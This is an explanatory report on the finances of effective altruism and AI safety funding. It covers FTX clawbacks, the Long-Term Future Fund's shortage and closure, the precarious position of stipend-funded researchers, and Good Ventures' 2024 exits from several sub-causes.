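When an American company files for bankruptcy, its remaining assets form an estate, which new managers run for the benefit of the people the company owes. The managers can sue to recover some of the payments the company made before it failed. This is called clawback, and it is meant to treat creditors fairly. Without it, whoever was paid just before the collapse would keep the money while everyone else lost out.

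The best-known rule for recovering payments covers the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX began in mid-August 2022. That rule alone would have missed most of the Future Fund's grants, since the fund had awarded at least $132 million by June. Bankruptcy law also lets an estate recover "fraudulent transfers" made up to two years before the filing, and estates can often use state laws that reach back about four years. A transfer can qualify if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent at the time and did not receive "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

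The second of these grounds makes charities especially vulnerable. An employee gives work in return for wages, and a landlord provides a building in return for rent, but a charity gives its donor nothing that creditors could use. The estate does not have to show that the charity knew about any fraud. Having already spent the money on its mission does not help the charity much either, because the estate is claiming a sum and not the particular dollars it handed over.

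A charity with $300,000 of unrestricted money and costs of $50,000 a month has six months of runway. If it had also received and spent a $500,000 FTX grant in the summer of 2022, a full clawback would leave it $200,000 short even if it stopped all its work that day. It could not cover the shortfall with restricted grants. A clawback is therefore paid from the unrestricted money that was supposed to protect the charity against losing a funder.

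The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims. In February 2023, it asked everyone the bankrupt companies had paid to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and he said that many planned to wait. A cautious charity that waited would be unlikely to spend money it might have to return a year later.

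### What recipients paid back

The estate began with the largest donations and worked downwards. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) reviewed the estate's work for the bankruptcy court. The forum post *FTX Examiner Report* reproduces a passage from it reporting that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest grants would cost more than it brought in. Even so, the post mentions many grantees with less than $50,000 who had been sent clawback letters.

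One of the biggest repayments came from Effective Ventures, an American and a British charity that were the legal home of several well-known effective altruism projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the settlement as $26,786,503, everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *habryka's Quick takes* quotes the British charity regulator, which put the British charity's part at $4,246,503. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, but the FTX estate gave up its claim to that money.

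All of the settlement money came either originally from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so new donations did not have to cover it. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Soon afterwards, Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become independent organizations over one to two years, partly because the episode had exposed the drawbacks of keeping them together. Projects in one legal entity share its debts, so even a project that had never applied to FTX could have a parent charity that owed the estate millions.

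The Center for AI Safety took longer to resolve matters with the estate. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it between May and September 2022, according to an October 2023 court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The Center had rejected a request from the estate, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports, so the estate asked the court to subpoena documents from it. The estate was not yet asking for repayment.

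The same month, Open Philanthropy gave the Center an exit grant, a final grant meant to help a grantee adjust when a funder leaves. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) lists the amount as $1,866,559 and describes it as about one year of operational support. If that is a fair measure of the Center's costs, the FTX money would have covered more than three years of them, a sum few young nonprofits could repay from reserves.

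Some recipients moved to return their FTX money without waiting for a demand. Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, had received a $30,000 grant through the regranting programme to help pay for an event. It began returning the money about a week after the collapse, according to its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022). The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit, had received $1.25 million. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set aside the full amount until it was clear how to return it. It returned the money in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all of its FTX money after settlement talks.

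The Alignment Research Center said its decision had been easy because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had spent theirs, especially on projects they would never have started without FTX, and that had poor prospects of raising more. The estate's finances later complicated the question. The Paypers' *FTX obtains court approval for its bankruptcy plan* reports that, under the plan the court approved in October 2024, FTX expected to pay customers at least 118% of what their accounts had been worth in November 2022. Many charities had already settled by the time the court approved the plan.

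The FTX estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure in May 2024 over about $5 million in donations (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024; Lever, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*, 2024). Molly White's newsletter counted more than thirty suits that the estate filed over a few days in November 2024, several of them against nonprofits and political committees.

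The two-year limit expired that month. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a grantee that had not been sued by then was probably safe, unless it had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding money did not extend the deadline. Grantees outside the United States had less certainty. One in New Zealand commented that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant. Another grantee waited until the deadline passed, then donated the whole grant to other charities.

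### The rescue and its limits

Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder of the same kinds of work, invited applications from grantees whom the Future Fund had promised money but not paid, and from those who had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The application required little new writing, and grantees could attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy said it would prioritize urgent cases that looked strong. For non-urgent applications it was unsure about, it would try to answer within six weeks but warned that it might take longer.

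It did not promise to replace what the fund had committed. It applied its usual standard, while giving some weight to continuity, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. It also expected its standard to rise because the field now had less money. The collapse therefore also affected organizations that had never taken money from FTX, because they would face a higher standard when they next applied.

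Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to support career-transition plans for individuals whose Future Fund grants had failed. That figure excludes its grants to organizations, which it lists separately. For a researcher who had left a job to take a Future Fund grant, a few months of income while looking for another post could matter more than a chance at a new research grant. Open Philanthropy also appealed to other donors who might give at least $250,000. The remaining help came mostly through existing relationships, such as those between the Alignment Research Center and its other supporters.

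The rescue covered AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. By the fund's own categories, 95 of its 262 grants, worth roughly $48 million, went to other areas, such as economic growth and improving public reasoning. Some of those projects might still have qualified, because the categories overlap. Open Philanthropy also contacted a few grantees in global health and animal welfare whose work fitted its other programmes. Still, up to about a third of the grantees had no obvious place to apply. Many of the people with the smallest grants also had no organization to pay them while they looked for new funding.

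### Which precautions would have helped

Funders usually leave for reasons related to the grantee, such as a disappointing project or a change in priorities that the grantee could see coming. The Future Fund's grantees, strong and weak alike, lost their funding on the same day because a cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. This made the money harder to replace. An organization with four equal funders, one of them FTX, kept three-quarters of its income but had to compete with hundreds of other grantees to replace the rest.

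The simplest precaution was to commit nothing until the money arrived. It would have spared Kettnaker a term at Cambridge that he could not pay for, though he would have started later. For an organization, it means hiring only with money already in the bank and not relying on later payments, even if a funder has promised them in writing. This slows growth, and because funders in the field often reward speed, a careful group could look unambitious beside one that hired at once. It also does not protect against clawback. Receiving the whole grant up front reduces the risk of a broken promise but increases the amount that a bankrupt funder's estate could later demand.

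A reserve would have helped with both the loss of a funder and a clawback, but only if it was larger than most charities keep. Six months of costs might carry a group through a search for a new funder, but a clawback of a year's spending would exceed that reserve. The Alignment Research Center was in a strong position because it had spent almost none of its grant. That was partly lucky timing, and no charity can plan to leave its grants unspent.

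After the collapse, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* advised checking the donor. Some institutions did ask basic questions. In the comments under the FTX Future Fund announcement, a representative of the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's 501(c)(3) status, which state tax law and its own policy required it to do. But the right paperwork would not have revealed the fraud, and an individual researcher had no way to audit an exchange. It was more useful to ask whether the money existed yet. The fund did not disclose an endowment, and its giving depended on the fortunes of a three-year-old company. This was public, and it gave even people who thought Bankman-Fried honest a good reason to treat the fund's longer-term promises as uncertain.

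Other funders could also have insured grantees against clawback, and some grantees asked Open Philanthropy to do this. Few of them would have had to repay much, so a guarantee might have been cheap and could have freed them to spend what they had. The objection was that an estate is more likely to sue, and less likely to settle cheaply, when it knows a rich foundation will pay. Open Philanthropy decided against a guarantee but would still consider ordinary grants to people worried about clawback. Those it turned down bore the risk, in most cases until November 2024.

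## The Long-Term Future Fund and the people who live on its grants

Few AI safety funders will consider a $40,000 grant to one person. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants of about that size for nine years, and many of the recipients lived on them. The fund was a regrantor and had to raise the money first, so a researcher on a six-month stipend depended on its donors as well as its managers, and might not know who the donors were.

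A regrantor can make its grantees safer by pooling money from many small donors, so that losing one has little effect. If one donor provides a large part of the money, though, its departure can affect every grantee at once. The fund itself can also close or change direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that in any year, and the fund relies on a single donor with an independent 10% chance of leaving. Its grantees then have a 19% chance of losing their funding that year (1 − 0.9²), nearly double the risk they would face if the donor funded them directly.

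### Where the fund's money came from

EA Funds, then a project of the charity Effective Ventures, ran the LTFF alongside three other funds, for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism community. The LTFF grew from 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) by Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund for most of that time.

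Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who worked on the LTFF, wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022. The rest included gifts from many individuals, whose giving seemed to rise and fall with technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' running costs. EA Funds said in August 2023 that Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF, and that her supervisor there sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and met regularly with Parikh, who led EA Funds.

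These ties made the field's funding look more varied than it was. A small group that got half of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy and half from the LTFF appeared to have two equal funders. But 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, which therefore supplied 70% of the group's income, directly or indirectly.

### The shortage of 2023

After FTX collapsed, many projects were looking for new funding, and donations to the LTFF were falling. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the fund with an offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. Both organizations wanted the LTFF to be more independent, so that it could support work Open Philanthropy rated lower and grantees could disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely. Bergal was to step down as chair for the same reason. Open Philanthropy also refused to match gifts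 from the largest existing funders, so that the LTFF would not come to depend on another of them.

Zhang and Parikh published the calculation behind their appeal for donations. The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well, or $6 million over six months, and wanted another $200,000 for running costs. Without a special appeal, they expected about $700,000 from individuals, which the match would turn into $2.1 million. That left them $4.1 million short. Filling the gap would take about $2 million more from donors. The first $1.05 million would become $3.15 million and use up the match, and the remaining $950,000 would be unmatched.

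If the appeal had raised exactly that amount, Open Philanthropy would have provided $3.5 million of the $6.2 million, or 56%, compared with 40% in 2022. Until the match ran out, its share of new money would be two-thirds. The match also magnified any fall in donations, since a cancelled $10,000 gift cost the fund $30,000. In the short term, the plan therefore increased the LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy, although it was meant to reduce it. It did give the managers a strong argument for new donors to contribute, and time to find them.

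By 13 September, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

During the shortage, the LTFF paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million in the 11 months from May 2023 to March 2024, according to its payout report. That was about $490,000 a month, half of what the managers had hoped to spend and roughly a third less than in the year before. The fund accepted 19% of applications, down from about 30%, although the two counts may treat obviously unsuitable applications differently. Its standard for grants rose several times, peaked around September 2023, and was back at about its early 2023 level when the report came out, so an application rejected in September might have succeeded unchanged a few months later.

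Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, reviewed a batch of AI safety applications that year and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund was on track to accept. Oliver Habryka, another manager, reported that many of the waiting applications came from MATS training programme participants who wanted to continue the research they had started there. He considered these applications stronger than usual and very urgent.

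### Closing with money in the bank

By April 2025, after the match had ended, Open Philanthropy still paid for EA Funds' operations but not its grants, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, so the LTFF relied on other donors to fund researchers. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) lists $602,000 for operations, mostly for the salaries of staff who process grants.

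The LTFF also depended on its legal home, Effective Ventures, which was splitting up after its FTX settlement. Effective Ventures' British charity dates the decision to split to November 2023 (EV UK, 2025). EA Funds joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, another Effective Ventures project, in mid-2025. The move caused trouble for applicants well before it happened. For some months, the application form required every grant to end by 31 August 2025, probably because of the coming separation. Commenting on the fund's announcement of its early 2025 round, someone who managed a project with several grants asked whether they would have to return unspent money, and therefore how quickly they should spend the LTFF's. The fund then lifted the rule.

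A few months later, EA Funds stopped processing new grants for June and July. It told people who applied after 9 May to expect no progress until at least 1 August. A researcher whose stipend ended on 31 May and who applied on 10 May would go at least two months without pay. The fund was also short of money around this time, which contributed to its rejection of Apart Research, a grantee it rated highly.

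In April 2026, EA Funds' new director wrote that the LTFF remained active while he looked for full-time leadership, and admitted that some applicants to EA Funds had waited too long for decisions. Four months later the LTFF closed, with about $3.7 million left to distribute. In the closing announcement, Parikh explained that he and the other managers had work they thought would do more good, and that other funders were now making many of the same kinds of grant. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had begun to limit what he would consider.

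The fund survived its worst shortage of money, then closed when its managers wanted to leave. Parikh did not want to hand the name to a new team, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A charity that checked only the fund's bank balance would have missed the risk that its managers might leave.

Parikh expects to distribute most of the remaining money through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose grants together. LTFF managers will help decide where their share goes, and the LTFF has already forwarded the applications of people who agreed to this. The round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, far more than the LTFF gave in any year. The donors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money already supports much of the field. Former LTFF applicants may therefore have a better chance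 of a grant but less of an alternative to the largest funders.

The closure also affected Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, which has split its Risks and Resilience Fund between the LTFF and a Longview Philanthropy fund since 2023. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Longview is closing its fund too. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. Starting in October 2026, Giving What We Can will hold some or all of the donations it receives until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027. A donor who gives in October to support a small AI safety project may have to wait until spring for the money to reach one.

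### Working from grant to grant

The average LTFF grant in the payout report was about $38,000. The report's main list includes about 48 grants from May to December 2023 that paid for people's time or study and stated a length. By a rough count, 21 were for six months, 19 were shorter and 8 were longer. The pay varied a lot, as these examples show.

| What the grant paid for | Length | Amount | Per month |
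|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether technical research suited the grantee | 2 months | $9,057 | $4,500 |
| Continuing a project from MATS | 6 months | $32,650 | $5,400 |
| Independent work on how AI models function internally | 6 months | $35,000 | $5,800 |
| Study to move into AI safety research | 6 months | $70,000 | $11,700 |
| Independent research on how AI could fix values in place | 12 months | $82,298 | $6,900 |
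| An established independent researcher's theoretical work | 12 months | $200,000 | $16,700 |

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* put a typical stipend at about $100,000 a year. Stipends probably differ partly because of location, experience and other income.

Even researchers with steady LTFF support could depend on short grants. The fund gave Logan Smith, who studies what happens inside language models, $40,000 every six months for two years. He was part of a team that published well-regarded work, yet his income depended on a new decision twice a year. Two other researchers received $14,880 each for a study they had already finished. Such grants reward good work, but only people who can afford to work unpaid can do a study in the hope of getting one.

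People on individual stipends are usually not employees of the fund, so they have no employer to pay into a pension or provide sick pay, and in the United States they have to arrange their own health insurance. American employees pay 7.65% of their wages in Social Security and Medicare tax, and their employers match it. A self-employed person pays both halves, about 15% in all, although not every stipend counts as self-employment income. Visas can be a bigger problem. The main skilled-work visas in the United States and Britain require an employer to sponsor the worker, which a fund paying a stipend from abroad would not normally do. Some researchers receive their grants through a fiscal sponsor. The LTFF's grant to Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, went through one called Ashgro.

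*A qualitative case* acknowledges that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor" and suggests that trainees do better with mentors and an organization around them. This is a manager's impression, and the grant list contains only amounts, dates and short descriptions, so neither source shows how many grantees had savings or a partner's income, or how many left the field because of a gap between grants.

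In early 2025, the LTFF set an application deadline of 15 February, promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay most grants by 30 April, 74 days after the deadline. A researcher on $40,000 for six months earns the equivalent of $80,000 a year. If the stipend ran out on the day of the deadline and the next payment came 74 days later, the annual rate over the whole period, including the gap, would drop to about $57,000. To avoid the gap, the researcher would have to apply with only three and a half months of results.

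Fixed-term academic posts are insecure too, and many postdoctoral researchers have to move to another city every few years for the next one. But a postdoctoral contract usually lasts one to three years, and the university, as the employer, deducts tax, usually contributes to a pension and can often sponsor a visa. The LTFF's managers saw a similar difference when they funded nine months of one student's Master's degree at Stanford. They thought a degree would be easier on him personally than independent research, because universities offer more social support and do more to protect students' mental health. They were less sure of this for doctorates. A university place is also only as secure as its funding, as the Cambridge student with an unpaid FTX grant discovered.

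### The case for short grants

Short grants let a funder try out people with no track record. Suppose a fund has $500,000 and pays each person $100,000 a year. It could support five people for a year, or it could spend $300,000 to support twelve people for three months and use the remaining $200,000 to keep the two most promising for another year.

Zhang and Parikh say one purpose of the LTFF is to make small early grants, which let people find out whether the work suits them and prepare them to approach larger funders. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* adds that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The new fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to succeed well enough to justify the rest. A fund that commits three years of salary to each applicant can't afford many failures.

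The disadvantage is that the other ten people have to look for work after three months. Three months is also a short time to judge research, and in practice the judgement has to come earlier. The LTFF's median response time in 2023 was about four weeks, and some applicants waited much longer, so someone on a three-month grant would have to reapply after two months or less. People with savings, a partner's salary or the right passport can accept these terms more easily, so a fund that uses short grants to find the best researchers may partly be selecting those who can afford to wait. The new fund's announcement acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead.

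A fund could keep most of the benefit by deciding on renewals before the money runs out and paying an extra month to people it turns down. In the example above, an extra month for the ten people would cost about $83,000, a sixth of the budget. The fund could then afford to keep only one of them for the full extra year. That is a lot of money for a small fund, but the fund would bear the cost instead of the people it had encouraged to try.

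A fund that is short of money can also give applicants part of what they ask for. In the comments on EA Funds' 2023 announcement, a volunteer organizer suggested doing this more often. Parikh replied that the LTFF did adjust budgets, but he worried that grantees might accept deals they would rather turn down because they felt unable to refuse a funder. The organizer answered that 30% of a request would be much better than a rejection. But accepting too little is riskier for someone whose rent depends on the grant. A researcher who accepts half a stipend may have to find other work, and the fund may then judge their half-time results against those of people it paid in full.

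### Higher pay as insurance

One response to the risk of losing funding at short notice is to pay workers in the field more so that they can save. They can take their savings to the next job, and the money doesn't depend on the employer's decisions. It is also safer from clawback, because staff have earned their wages. Another reason to pay more is that many workers give up better-paid work to join the field. Miles's $71,000 stipend, for instance, was well below what the LTFF thought he could earn elsewhere.

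The argument against higher pay is that it uses up money the employer could have kept in reserve. For example, a charity with five staff who cost $80,000 each spends $400,000 a year, or about $33,000 a month, so an unrestricted reserve of $200,000 gives it six months of runway. If it has an extra $80,000 this year and adds it to the reserve, its runway rises to 8.4 months. If it instead raises everyone's pay by 20%, its monthly costs rise to $40,000 and its runway falls to five months.

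The raise gives each worker another $16,000 before tax, or perhaps $10,700 after it. Someone who saved it all and lived on $4,000 a month could cover 2.7 months of living costs. Together with five months of pay, that would protect workers for 7.7 months, almost as long as the larger reserve would. But the charity would have three fewer months to find a new funder and keep the team together. The calculation also assumes that people save the whole raise, which few will do.

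A reserve is usually better for an organization with a good chance of replacing its main funder, while higher pay is better for staff who expect to leave or who doubt that the board would use the reserve to keep them. The reserve protects only people still on the payroll, and a board that wants to extend its runway may start by ending contractors' agreements. An employer could partly address this by promising severance pay in advance and setting aside money for it. Severance goes only to people who lose their jobs, so the same sum protects them better than a general raise would.

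Independent researchers have no employer to hold a reserve for them, so any reserve has to come from their stipends. Raising stipends from $100,000 to $120,000 a year would reduce what $1 million can fund from ten years of one person's work to just over eight. If a researcher saved a full year's increase after tax, it would cover a little over three months of expenses at $4,000 a month, enough to have covered the 74-day wait in the LTFF's early 2025 round.

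## Good Ventures' exits in 2024 and how funders leave responsibly

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which are narrow fields within its larger programmes, such as shrimp welfare within farm animal welfare. It said the cuts amounted to less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It also would not enter new causes in the near term by default, but it expected to keep increasing its grants in the fields where it stayed.

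Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes, so grantees and other donors pieced one together in online discussions. Their list included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as insects and farmed shrimp. It also included digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, though there Good Ventures was at least partly declining to enter a field that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore. One commenter added gene editing. In AI safety, Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures' support, and late in 2024 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

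### The reasons

Good Ventures said it had added new fields so quickly that it was stretched too thin. Each field took time and energy that its leaders had not planned for, and they wanted to give in fewer areas that they felt more committed to. The foundation stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It apologized to the grantees and accepted that it was probably passing up good opportunities.

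ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, with revenue of $1.51 billion and expenses of $377 million. A grantee that had checked whether the foundation could afford to keep funding it would have found no financial reason for concern.

Moskovitz gave a fuller account in the comments under a forum post by Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. He said that grants used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, that they caused him stress, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did. He had disagreed with the results too often to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement alone. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and would rather see "someone who actually feels strongly about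 that take the wheel". The cuts were mostly in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. Many readers took him to be talking about his reputation. He replied that reputation was only part of the reason, and withdrew an early comment that had seemed to confirm their interpretation.

Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. He thought more funders would make funding steadier, partly by taking some of the burden off Good Ventures. On this view, funder concentration puts grantees at risk and also strains the funder, making it more likely to leave. Berger apologized for the surprise. He also warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher standard for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention,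 so the effects would reach beyond the sub-causes Good Ventures was leaving.

### A small cut for the funder

A cut of this size can close organizations. Suppose a foundation gives away $700 million a year and decides to leave a field that receives 1% of it, or $7 million. The field consists of seven groups that each spend $1 million a year, all of it from the foundation, so the exit would remove their whole income. If the field belonged to a programme with a budget of $100 million, the cut would be only 7% of that programme. It would therefore fall within both of Good Ventures' limits, which are based on the funder's budget rather than the grantees'.

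The seven groups would also start looking for money from the same few donors at the same time. A commenter on Berger's post compared this to a mass layoff. American rules require more notice when many people lose their jobs together, because they will all be looking for similar work in the same place. The commenter thought the funder owed its grantees some patience as it left, though not permanent support, because its earlier grants had helped to put them in this position.

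The real proportions were similar. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that promotes scientific research on wild animal welfare, received $2 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. This was about half of its budget, according to its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, and about 0.5% of the Good Ventures Foundation's expenses in 2024. It was an even smaller share of Moskovitz and Tuna's total giving if they also gave through other channels.

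### What happened to the grantees

Within about four months, a new foundation, The Navigation Fund, made a non-binding offer to replace the lost money through the end of 2026 for the animal welfare groups that had been receiving regular grants. Several of the affected groups described their situations on a November 2024 forum page, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The table combines their accounts with Wild Animal Initiative's.

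| Grantee | Reliance on Open Philanthropy | Existing money due to end | Replacement by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half of its budget | June 2026 | About $1 million, for the second half of 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding | End of 2025 | About one year |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | Not stated | August 2025 | About $200,000 a year through 2026 |
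| Rethink Priorities, a research group | Much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals | Not stated | Insect work through 2026, other projects not secure |
| Scientists studying insect welfare | Not stated | Not stated | Partial, through the new Arthropoda Foundation |

None of these groups reported closing, but the replacement money left most of them dependent on one source again. The Shrimp Welfare Project replaced one dominant funder with another. Wild Animal Initiative put the chance that The Navigation Fund would renew its grant above 50% for 2027 and below 50% for 2028. The fund's $1 million added only three months to Wild Animal Initiative's runway at its usual spending of $4 million a year, or five months if it cut spending by 40%.

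Wild Animal Initiative therefore aimed for a budget that needed neither funder by the end of 2027. It set out to raise $240,000, or 12% of the yearly grant it was losing, by the end of 2024 from donors giving $10,000 or less. Most of the savings came from its grants to university researchers. *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* cut the budget for these grants from $2 million to $670,000 and kept staffing roughly level. Good Ventures' decision thus reduced a funding source by two-thirds for academics who may never have dealt with it. A year later, *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* set a target budget of $4.1 million that included two new staff.

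Rethink Priorities was better protected because it works in several fields. It suspected it had also lost significant funding for research on digital minds, but Open Philanthropy continued to support other parts of the organization and later offered to match up to $400,000 in donations to its global health work. Groups that The Navigation Fund's offer did not cover were the least protected. Animal Ethics, for example, was excluded because it had never received Open Philanthropy money for its work on wild animals. The fund planned no further grants in that field until at least 2027.

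Less is public about the AI safety groups. Late in 2024, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that the catastrophic risks team had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had recently left. He did not say how much those groups received. He also said that the other donors turned down most of the team's recommendations. Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. The grantmaker disputed this, at least for his own team.

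### Notice, tapering and exit grants

A departing funder can warn its grantees early, reduce its grants in steps, pay a final exit grant, introduce grantees to other funders, and explain candidly why it is leaving. Good Ventures did some of these well in 2024 and others less well.

Good Ventures gave long notice by the field's standards. After the announcement, Wild Animal Initiative had 24 months of funding left, the Shrimp Welfare Project had 18 and the New York University programme had 14. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund had about a day. Even 14 months is enough to go through a full SFF round and have some time left if the application fails.

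The amount of notice seems to have depended partly on where each group was in its grant cycle. New York University's previous grant dated from August 2022. If it was meant to last two years, the programme would have run out of money about two months after the announcement without further help. In July 2024 it received an exit grant of $200,000, which Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) describes as operational support. The grant covered roughly a year, like the one the Center for AI Safety had received in 2023. Exit grants are most useful to groups like this one, whose existing money is about to run out for reasons unrelated to the exit.

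Good Ventures kept its support for Wild Animal Initiative at $2 million a year for the last two years and then stopped. It could have spread the same $4 million over three years, as $2 million, $1.33 million and $0.67 million, so that the gap to fill grew by about $0.67 million a year. A taper like this lets the grantee learn whether it can raise replacement money while most of its income is still safe, but the grantee has to start raising that money a year earlier. A grantee that is allowed to carry money forward can create its own taper by cutting its spending immediately. Wild Animal Initiative partly did this when it cut its research grants 18 months before the money was due to end.

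The length of an exit can also matter because funders sometimes come back. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced in an update to Berger's post that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. The update did not mention animal welfare. It came fifteen and a half months after the exits, so a group that worked only on digital minds and had a one-year exit grant would have run out of money before it could apply again. A funder that leaves because its attention is limited, and not because it doubts the work, is more likely to return, so a few extra months of support could make a large difference.

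### Introductions and reasons

Berger publicly invited other donors to take on the areas that Good Ventures was leaving, and Open Philanthropy brought forward its plans to advise more philanthropists. Without a list of the affected grantees, though, other donors could not easily tell where the gaps were. The Navigation Fund also did not list the groups it was rescuing, reportedly because at least one of them feared that being named would damage its reputation. A funder could avoid this problem by asking each grantee whether it wants to be named.

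Introductions also help more if they come before a funder decides to leave. Habryka said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to let other donors give to the same causes. He acknowledged that it was reasonable for them to leave this work to Tallinn. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. Another commenter pointed out that most grants in the field cover only the cost of the work, leaving charities nothing to spend on finding new donors. A funder that wants its grantees to rely on it less may have to pay for their fundraising.

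A grantee needs to know why its funder is leaving to decide what to do next. If the funder thinks the work is poor, the grantee should change it or stop. If the funder is overstretched, the grantee should look elsewhere and keep in touch. Good Ventures' public statement that the exits did not reflect on the work helped grantees, who could show it to other donors. But some commenters suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna did not believe in the work. Moskovitz's own comments partly supported this, since he listed low conviction among his reasons. He declined to explain individual decisions because he expected each explanation to start another argument. This was understandable after he had spent hours answering critics, but it left grantees to guess which reason applied to them.

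### Handing a programme to a new organization

Open Philanthropy had left a field in a more elaborate way in 2021, when it closed its programme on American criminal justice reform and moved the staff to a new grantmaking organization, Just Impact. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the money could do more good through charities in poorer countries, but that the team's work had impressed them and they did not want to shut it down. They promised about $50 million over three and a half years and said more might follow. Open Philanthropy later listed the grant as $52 million.

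*With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021) reports that five other donors committed another $39 million at the start. The programme had spent more than $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. The seed grant was about $15 million a year. If the $39 million covered the same period as the grant, the total was about $26 million a year, so the field's funding may not have fallen at first.

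The team had probably been advising some of the new donors for years. According to the 2021 article, it had made or advised on more than $250 million in grants, nearly twice the total that Robinson and Berger reported for Open Philanthropy's own grants, and the difference is probably other donors' money. Grantees also kept dealing with people who knew their work. But most of them now depended on a regrantor with one main funder, since Open Philanthropy had provided 57% of Just Impact's initial money. If Open Philanthropy did not renew its grant in 2025, they could lose its support a second time, this time through Just Impact.

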